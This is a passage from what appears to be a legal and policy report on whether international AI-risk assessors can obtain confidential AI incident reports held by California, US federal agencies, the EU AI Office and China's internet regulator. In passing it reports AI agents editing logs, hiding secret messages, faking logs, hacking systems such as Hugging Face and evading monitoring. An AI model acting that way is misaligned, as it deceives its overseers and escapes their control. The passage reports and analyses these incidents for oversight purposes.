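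The argument has two weaknesses. First, the provision appears among rules for an AI cybersecurity playbook, a guide to sharing information about threats, so the Legislature may have meant it to apply only there. Second, SB 53's exemption is in the Business and Professions Code, so it may not count as an express provision of the Public Records Act. Cal OES could instead rely on the public-interest test, which would be convincing for details of a security flaw but much less so for the bare fact that a model had edited some logs.

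#### Selective disclosure

Even if Cal OES may release a report, it generally cannot release it to only one outsider. Under the Public Records Act, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public waives the exemption, and anyone else may then request the record. The rule grew out of *Black Panther Party v. Kehoe* (1974). A state bureau had shown complaints about debt collectors to the collectors but refused to show them to the public, and a California appeal court held that officials could not disclose them selectively.

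This rule sensibly guards against favouritism, but it makes confidential scientific review difficult. If Cal OES gave the log-editing report to an independent scientist, a rival developer could then ask for it. A promise of secrecy from the scientist would not prevent the waiver. SB 53's separate exemption may fall outside the rule, but Cal OES could not safely assume so, because the rule extends to exemptions in "similar provisions of law".

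One of the Act's exceptions to waiver might help. An agency keeps the exemption when it discloses a record to a governmental agency that agrees to treat it as confidential. Only people authorised in writing by the head of the receiving agency may see the record, and they may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law.

It is unclear whether a foreign agency counts as a governmental agency under the exception. Britain's AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, is at least part of a government. The UN panel has a weaker case because its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and the UN is an organisation of governments, not a governmental agency. The exception also preserves confidentiality only after a lawful disclosure, so Cal OES would still need authority to disclose the reports, which the transmission clause does not provide.

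### The route through Washington

The federal government is the only listed recipient with regular foreign partners. In principle, Cal OES could send an incident report to a federal body, which could send it to a partner such as the British institute. That partner could then show it to the people writing an international assessment.

The first step is the easiest because the transmission clause permits it and the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard already have representatives in the state's cybersecurity centre. The centre must share cyber threat information with Homeland Security in a way that "preserves business confidentiality". California and the federal agencies therefore have a working relationship and would not need to establish one during a crisis, although membership in the centre doesn't give every federal representative access to the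 portal.

The centre, which includes a representative of the University of California, also coordinates information sharing with academic institutions and non-governmental organisations. A researcher might therefore receive a warning about an attack technique that an AI agent had used. The warning would be valuable, but it would normally leave out facts that identify the company, and scientists often need those facts to judge the evidence.

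The centre must develop the playbook by 1 January 2027. Information about cyber threats or defences that people share under it will be confidential, and only approved state employees and contractors may receive it. If a developer used the playbook to share technical details of an attack and SB 53 to file its four-item report, the federal government could receive the report without the useful technical details.

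#### FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act

A report that reaches a federal agency becomes subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law on public access to federal records. California's exemption does not bind the agency, which can withhold the report only under an exemption in federal law. The most relevant is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person, a term that includes states and companies.

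In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An SB 53 filing would probably pass that test. Cal OES tells developers that they can submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially, although the statute uses that word only for the summaries.

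The information must also be commercial, which is less certain. In a 2023 case about the suppliers of an execution drug, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A description of a new training method is plainly commercial, but a sentence stating that a model edited its logs might not be, even if it embarrassed the company. The federal agency might then have to release that sentence to anyone who asked, unless another exemption applied, such as the one for law enforcement.

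Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold information, but the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information "to any extent not authorized by law." An offender faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from their job. The Act applies to sharing information privately with a foreign official as well as to publishing it.

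In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Labor Department had relied on its own regulations as authorisation to release a contractor's employment data. The Supreme Court held that such regulations can authorise disclosure only if they rest on power that Congress has granted for the purpose, and that a general power to manage the department's records was not enough. A federal official who wants to send an AI company's secrets abroad therefore needs a statute, or a regulation with a proper statutory basis, that allows it.

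The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the closest scientific links to assessors of any federal body. The centre tests models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. The institute may cooperate with international standards bodies, but after *Chrysler* that is a weak basis for disclosing secrets. The rules are stricter still for cooperative research agreements, the standard contracts between federal laboratories and companies, because federal law bars a laboratory from disclosing confidential commercial information that its partner supplies under one.

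The Washington route therefore works mainly for the least secret facts. A federal agency could probably tell a British counterpart that a model had edited its logs on 3 March. It would need specific authority or the developer's consent to lawfully send the training details that might explain why. The British institute would then have to decide whether scientists from 30 other countries could see what it had received. A long chain of discretionary decisions is a poor basis for an annual report, particularly since any refusal ends the process and nobody has to explain it.

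### Trade secrets as property

California's legislature could fix this by adding international assessors to the list of recipients or ordering Cal OES to publish the reports. It has considerable freedom to do this for future reports, but the US Constitution makes it harder for trade secrets already in the state's files, because the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

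The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides to register them for sale. Congress later allowed the agency to use the data when considering rivals' applications and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that publishing them could amount to a taking.

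The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation for the government to defeat.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
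- After September 1978, companies knew that the agency could use and disclose their data. Those that still applied had accepted the terms in exchange for permission to sell their products.

California's existing files most resemble the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978, because developers have sent internal-use summaries under a statute that calls the process confidential. If the legislature ordered Cal OES to publish them in 2027, a company could claim compensation for any trade secret it lost. *Monsanto* does not necessarily let the company stop publication, since the usual remedy for a taking is money. But a secret about training a leading model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and few legislators would vote to risk owing that much.

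A new rule for reports filed after a certain date would be safer, as it was for pesticides after 1978. The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto received a licence to sell pesticide in return for its data, whereas SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model and gives the developer no licence. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Allowing the companies to keep selling cigarettes did not justify taking their recipes. AI developers would surely cite that case against a law that made them publish their methods.

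These protections apply only to trade secrets. The log-editing report contains no method that a competitor could use, and damage to a company's reputation is not a loss of trade-secret property. The legislature could probably require Cal OES to publish such reports after removing genuine secrets. *Monsanto* is a much better argument against publishing internal-use summaries than four-item incident reports.

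### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A current case tests these principles on AI training data. At the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued in federal court in California to block the law. The company argued that the required summaries would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law did not make clear how much it had to reveal.

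Some objections to California's AB 2013 are reasonable. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 categories that a developer's data summary must address, including how the developer cleaned and processed its data and when it first used each dataset. Companies regard how they choose and treat data as a large part of their advantage. The law also covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before California adopted it, so some developers may have gathered their data without knowing they would have to describe it.

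The law asks only for a "high-level summary", and the state has not issued guidance on how much detail is enough. This supports xAI's claim that the law is vague but weakens its claim about trade secrets, since companies such as OpenAI have kept their summaries general.

In March 2026 the judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not shown that the summaries would reveal particular secrets. Developers therefore still had to publish them. The order did not finally decide the constitutional claims. If xAI won on trade secrets, the ruling would threaten laws that require publication without an adequate exception for secrets. SB 53 would be at much less risk because it allows redactions and confidential filing.

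### New York and Illinois

LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The table compares California's specific exemption with the other two states' general public-records protections, which apply in addition to any provisions in their AI laws.

| State | Incident reporting | Protection from public-records requests |
|---|---|---|
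| California | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | SB 53 exempts the reports entirely |
| New York | Within 72 hours, once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | Agencies may withhold trade secrets, and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position |
| Illinois | Required under SB 315 | The general records law exempts trade secrets and commercial information that a company claims as confidential, if release would cause it competitive harm |

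The general protections in New York and Illinois depend on commercial harm, so on their own they would cover an account of a training method better than a bare description of misbehaviour. None of these protections gives a foreign scientist a right to a confidential document. An assessor would also need a separate legal basis in each state, because permission from New York would not bind Cal OES.

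One serious incident may nevertheless result in similar reports to all three states. If any one state lawfully published the facts, an assessor could cite them without the other two states' reports. The facts would then stay confidential only if all three states withheld them, which gives companies a reason to prefer a single federal system.

### Filings so far and the federal alternative

California has not made public how many incident reports it has received. Cal OES's page about the law gives no figure. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists the first annual report on incidents as due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027.

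*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold, so the best-known candidate for an incident report may not be in the files. There are probably few internal-use summaries as well. LawAI counted only one large frontier developer in January, which implied four summaries a year under the default schedule. Five such developers would file 20. An expert could read all of them in a week, so volume is no reason to deny assessors access.

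The federal government may change the system before the system produces much evidence. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and requested proposals for a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Newsom proposed to strengthen it. But Congress could override it, or a court could find that it conflicts with federal law.

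SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES has designated it. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard and then meets it, California treats the developer as having complied with the state's reporting section. A developer that makes the declaration but fails to meet the standard violates California's law.

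The federal standard need not require developers to report to California. For example, if Cal OES designated the disclosure process that the White House announced in October, developers could send their incident reports only to federal officials. Those reports would fall under FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act from the start, and the state's annual figures might not include them.

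## The EU AI Office's files and the confidentiality rule in Article 78

The EU's AI Office can collect far more information than Cal OES, whose incident form has only four items. The AI Office can receive a full risk assessment of a model, order the developer to answer questions about it and then test the model. Article 78 of the AI Act limits who else may see this information. One paragraph of the article lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators, but neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report is a regulator.

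### What the AI Office can hold

Some material reaches the AI Office automatically, and some arrives only if the office asks for it.

| Material | Legal basis | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations | Article 52 | Automatically, within two weeks |
| Safety frameworks and Model Reports | Code of Practice | Automatically, but only from signatories |
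| Serious-incident reports | Article 55, with deadlines in the Code | Automatically, after an incident |
| Technical documentation | Article 53 and Annex XI | On request |
| Other documents and answers to questions | Article 91 | On request |
| Results of the office's own tests | Article 92 | Only if the office evaluates the model |

With the technical documentation, assessors could answer many questions that they now have to settle by estimation. Annex XI requires it to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the compute and time used for training, the energy consumption, and the source and selection of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods, the results and any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). But the provider only has to write this documentation and keep it up to date,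 and it stays with the company until the AI Office asks for it.

A company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report, without being asked, by the time it places the model on the market. It may instead send an interim version by then and the full report within 15 business days. The report must explain how the company ran and scored its tests, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities and, where possible, how the results compare with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For the hypothetical novice study, the office would therefore learn what kind of tasks produced the scores of 25 and 40 per cent, and could read a few of the answers. A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duty to assess its model's risks but hasn't committed to sending a Model Report, so the office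 may have to ask for the evidence.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
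- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. It must identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, as far as it knows them. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which may include near misses.

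If OpenAI had been subject to these deadlines for the Hugging Face intrusion and had connected the attack to its own models on 19 July, its first report would have been due by 24 July and its first update by 21 August. METR published its findings about secret messages and faked logs a few days later, so OpenAI could have included them in the next update, due by 18 September.

The AI Office also receives tips. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a model provider. Contractors left out of SB 53's whistleblower protections can use it. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about the provider.

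The office's own tests could be the most valuable material, because the results wouldn't depend on the company's account. A Commission regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

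### The first months of enforcement

Before 2 August, the AI Office depended on providers' cooperation. It received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before its enforcement powers began.

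The first compulsory requests followed in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked developers of very advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training-data summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

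By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents. The AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Diário de Notícias reports in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the leading companies had answered the August safety questions by early November. On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

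Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the second round was needed because the AI Office had received incident reports from both companies but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Europe's files therefore appear to contain reports on the kind of incident that California considered below its threshold. But the files are incomplete, partly because, in Virkkunen's view, companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. Even an assessor with full access to the files could not use them to count the incidents reliably.

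Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the AI Office can demand reports about models in testing, because they argue that the Act's research exemption covers such models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* carries his reply and quotes four members of the European Parliament who see a gap in the law. If the lawyers are right, companies could have withheld much of what the office knows about escapes during testing, and they could send less in future.

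The office is still developing its ability to run tests. AFP reports that the EU tested Mythos, but only after a months-long delay that followed American export-control orders. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Regnier says the Act has already made providers hand over information, but he declined to give AFP any details.

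### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to simplify its implementation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* gives the wording of Article 78 from shortly before the amendments took effect. A major change to the confidentiality rule is unlikely because the Omnibus dealt largely with other matters, such as the deadlines for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments and can be used to check the current wording.

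Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation", which takes in outside experts as well as officials. They must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, in a way that protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets
- the effective application of the Act, including inspections and audits
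- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Article 78 imposes a duty to protect confidential information, but a confidential file may also contain many facts that are not confidential. EU officials have a similar duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), an EU court set three conditions for that duty to apply. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must objectively deserve protection. The court added that a company fined for breaking competition law had no special claim to keep the details of its offence secret.

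A new training method would easily meet these conditions. The statement that novices scored 40 per cent with a model's help might not, if releasing it would only embarrass the company. The company would reply that a rival could learn something from the figure, and the Commission would have to judge whether that was serious harm.

The trade-secret protection has exceptions, taken from Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which cover activities such as journalism and revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. These exceptions would be a weak basis for sending files to a scientific panel every year.

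Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The AI Office therefore can't demand a document merely because it would improve an international report. The duty to delete also hinders research, because an assessor in 2031 who wanted to compare five years of novice studies might find that the office had lawfully deleted the early ones.

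Paragraph 3 mainly concerns high-risk systems that police, border and immigration authorities use, so it matters little for general-purpose models.

Paragraph 4 is more promising because it preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If several developers reported that agents were leaving each other messages on public software registries, the Commission could warn the people who run those registries without naming any developer. Assessors could cite a public warning immediately. But the paragraph only stops the earlier paragraphs from overriding rights that exist elsewhere. It creates no new right to share files, and the AI Act gives international assessors no such right.

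### Foreign bodies and paragraph 5

Only paragraph 5 expressly allows the Commission to send confidential information outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange it with "regulatory authorities of third countries", where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. They must first conclude a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". The table applies the clause to some possible recipients.

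| Possible recipient | Regulatory authority? | Of a third country? | Eligible for an arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | No | No, part of an international organisation | No |
| Writers of the International AI Safety Report | No | No | No |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| South Korea's science ministry, which enforces the country's AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

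The British institute is the most important doubtful case, because it hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. It is part of a government department, but the British government said when founding the institute that it was not a regulator. The American centre's parent body describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. A generous lawyer might count the whole British department as the authority, since ministers make rules, but "regulatory authorities" would then mean little more than "governments", which the drafters could easily have written.

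Even an eligible regulator would be a poor intermediary. South Korea's ministry would have to keep whatever it received confidential, so it could not simply hand a Model Report to Bengio's team. Adequate confidentiality would be hard to guarantee under an arrangement that let the ministry show documents to scientists from 30 countries.

There is no public sign that the Commission has concluded any arrangement under paragraph 5. In November 2024, the AI Office signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore that covers information exchange and joint testing. But a general agreement to exchange information doesn't necessarily protect companies' secrets, and Singapore's safety institute may not be a regulator. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has said that Brussels is seeking international cooperation on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Those talks could produce a multilateral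 arrangement, which paragraph 5 permits, but the recipients would have to be regulators.

### The wider clause in chemicals law

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, has a broader sharing clause. The regulation requires companies to submit safety data to the European Chemicals Agency. Article 120 allows disclosure of that data to any government or national authority outside the EU, or to an international organisation, if the recipient has an agreement with the EU on carrying out chemicals legislation and protects confidential information as agreed.

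Similar wording in the AI Act would make the British institute eligible as part of a government, whether or not it was a regulator. The UN would be eligible as an international organisation and could sign an agreement that covered its panel. The Safety Report is neither a government nor an organisation, so it would still have to rely on its British hosts.

An exact copy of Article 120 would not be enough, because the agreements it allows must serve the implementation or management of legislation. The UN panel reviews science and does not implement or manage legislation. Legislators who wanted the panel to receive documents would have to add scientific assessment as a permitted purpose and decide how the panel could publish conclusions based on those documents.

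REACH also separates results from secrets more clearly than the AI Act does. Under Article 119, the agency must publish the result of each toxicological study free online. It also publishes the fuller study summaries, unless a company gives a good reason to withhold them. An equivalent rule for AI would make the scores of 25 and 40 per cent public and let the company argue for keeping the tasks secret. The AI rule would need a stronger security exception than the chemicals rule, since a list of attacks that worked on a model could help people repeat them.

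### Requests for public access to documents

An assessor can also ask the Commission for a document as a member of the public. Regulation 1049/2001 gives people in the EU a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies, and the Commission extends the right to people elsewhere. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. A refused applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court. This route suits a body that must be open about its sources, because a document the Commission releases to one applicant is effectively public.

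The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exceptions for public security and international relations have no such override. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

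#### The clinical-data cases

The most encouraging precedents for assessors concern medicines. PTC Therapeutics, an American drug company, tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical trial report on its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The Court of Justice ruled for the agency in January 2020, holding that it didn't have to presume that the whole report was confidential. PTC had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it, and the risk had to be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. On the same day, the court reached a similar result on toxicology reports for a veterinary medicine made by Intervet.

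Like a clinical trial report, a Model Report describes tests, results and a judgement about risk. An assessor could therefore argue that the Commission should examine the report passage by passage and release the novice study's scores and sample sizes.

The comparison is weaker in another respect. EU law stops a rival drug company from relying on the original company's trial data for several years, which limits the harm to the original company from publication. AI developers have no equivalent protection if a competitor learns from their Model Reports.

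The EU courts also accept a general presumption of secrecy for some kinds of file. They accepted it for state-aid files in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010) and for cartel files in *Commission v EnBW* (2014), partly because special rules restrict who may see those files. The Commission's August regulation similarly restricts access once the Commission opens proceedings that may end in a fine. An assessor would therefore probably have a better chance of getting a Model Report before such proceedings than during them.

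The public-interest override is hard to use. The applicant has to identify a specific interest, and a general appeal to transparency is not normally enough. EU law presumes an overriding interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and in 2019 the General Court relied on that rule when it annulled refusals to release studies on glyphosate, a weedkiller. An AI researcher would have to prove the interest without the help of such a presumption.

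In one case that did concern AI, Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later sat in the European Parliament, sought documents about an EU-funded project to detect lies at borders. In 2021 the General Court let the responsible agency withhold details of the project's technology, but faulted it for also withholding more general material on ethics and law. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. A court that treated a Model Report the same way might order the release of the general discussion of risk but protect the test methods, which an assessor needs most.

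Litigation is also slow. PTC sued in 2015 and lost its final appeal more than four years later. If a developer fought as long over a Model Report, the model would probably be out of use by the time the assessor received the report.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

A few scientists may see confidential European evidence while they work on an international assessment. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Bengio among them, and he also chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

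Panel members do not automatically get access to the AI Office's files. Under Article 91, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its tasks. Under the August regulation, the Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without the usual open call. On 9 October, the Commission convened the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's notice lists these topics but doesn't indicate whether members saw any company documents.

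Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to keep the information they obtain confidential, and all 60 have signed a declaration of confidentiality. The duty still applies when a member writes for another body. Suppose Bengio learned through the panel that the developer in the hypothetical example had run an earlier novice trial with a score of 60 per cent. He could not put the figure in the Safety Report or mention it to another writer. He would also have to avoid hints, such as insisting without explanation that the team drop the published score of 40 per cent.

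He could ask the writers to add a warning about selective reporting if public evidence supported one. He could also leave that passage to someone else, though colleagues might guess why.

Members can lawfully carry their general expertise from one body to the other. Someone who has read 20 Model Reports will know which test methods tend to be weak and what to look for in a system card. A member could also ask the AI Office to publish a particular finding. Either way, the assessment would still need public evidence for its claims.

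### How strict the secrecy should be

The best argument for strict secrecy is that it encourages companies to be candid. Often only the company knows about a near miss, and the AI Office can't request a document it doesn't know exists. If a company expected scientists from 30 countries to read its incident reports, its lawyers would probably cut the reports to the legal minimum. The office would then have less information, and assessors would gain little.

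An office that keeps Model Reports from every leading developer is also an obvious target for spies, and sharing the reports with more recipients increases the risk of a leak. When journalists asked in the spring how the Commission would secure its access to frontier models, Regnier offered no specifics, The Decoder reports. Disclosure also carries legal risk, because the EU courts treat the protection of business secrets as a general principle of EU law, and a company could seek damages if the Commission wrongly released one.

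But these arguments apply only to information that is actually secret, and companies often claim more than that. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 per cent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained information they claimed as confidential. The figure does not show how many of the claims were unfounded, but the office also found that the regulator lacked the resources to challenge many of them, so companies had little reason to limit their claims. xAI failed to get California's AI training-data law suspended partly because it could not identify particular secrets that the law would expose.

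The Commission's August regulation has a sensible remedy for excessive claims of confidentiality, but it applies only in proceedings that may lead to a fine. In those proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify its claims document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each deletion. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. It can also publish information over the company's objection if the information isn't confidential or there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has one week to object before the Commission takes a reasoned decision.

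The same regulation lets named outside advisers to an accused company see documents without redactions, on the Commission's terms and, if necessary, in its own building. They may use what they read only for the company's defence and related legal proceedings, so the procedure doesn't help assessors at present. But it shows that the Commission believes it can let selected outsiders read trade secrets without making them public.

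Ordinary Model Reports fall outside both procedures. The simplest improvement would be for signatories to send a redacted version with each report and for the AI Office to publish it. They could prepare the redacted version while writing the original, when they still remember which details are sensitive.

This would also be less work for the AI Office than redacting old files itself. The office has few people to spare. AFP puts its staff at about 125, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a total of 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety. Both international assessors could also read published redacted reports without any confidentiality arrangement. For the novice study, such a report could give the scores and the numbers of participants and earlier trials, but leave out the tasks.

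## China's algorithm filings and security assessments

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, receives files on hundreds of public AI services, while the EU's AI Office holds detailed files on a small number of powerful models. The Chinese files include results from a test with fixed sample sizes and pass marks. The test mostly checks whether a service produces illegal or offensive content, so the files would reveal little about catastrophic risk even if foreign scientists could read them. The public can see only a list of the services that have filed, and the filing rules have no clause that lets the CAC share the rest abroad.

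### The two filings

The older filing requirement, for algorithms, comes from rules in force since March 2022, which DigiChina, a Stanford project, translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules apply to algorithms that rank, recommend, search for or generate content. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway many people or move them to act. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must use a national online system to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

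Rules on deep synthesis (text, images, audio or video that AI generates or alters) widened the filing duty in January 2023. According to the translation by CYRILLA, a database of digital law, both the providers of these services and the firms that supply their technology must follow the 2022 filing procedure. If a company licenses a voice-cloning model to a video app, both the company and the app's operator must file. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, also require app stores to check that such services have filed. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, lists short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols among the services that may fall under these rules.

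The second filing is for generative AI services, under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. The draft measures would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final version limits this duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice this includes most public chatbots, which need both a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

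The measures have no compute threshold, so a developer may have to file for a small chatbot but not for a much stronger model. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer kept a powerful model for its own researchers, it would not have to file with the CAC. California, by contrast, receives a summary of the risks when a large frontier developer keeps a model for internal use.

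Companies apply through their local cyberspace office and normally complete the generative AI filing before launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that, as part of the process, local officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). An app that simply calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a local registration.

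### The security assessment

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 contains the current test. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but one of its purposes is to support filings. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, comes with a warning that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

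The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion, pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter most in services such as medical advice

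A company first checks its training data and then tests the model's answers.

| Step | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Check each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Check the training data by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Check the training data with software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
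| Check the model's answers by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Check the model's answers with software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Ask questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Ask questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

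The questions a chatbot should answer include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't pass by refusing everything political. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and must update the list weekly and the question banks monthly.

The test of answers is a better-specified measurement than anything SB 53 requires. A score of 90 per cent on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The standard also defines a model's content as its direct output, so a filter that removes bad answers afterwards should not improve the score.

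Two companies' scores still aren't comparable, because each company assembles its own questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each other risk, for a total of 1,130. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the company chooses the topics of the other 870 and the difficulty of all 2,000.

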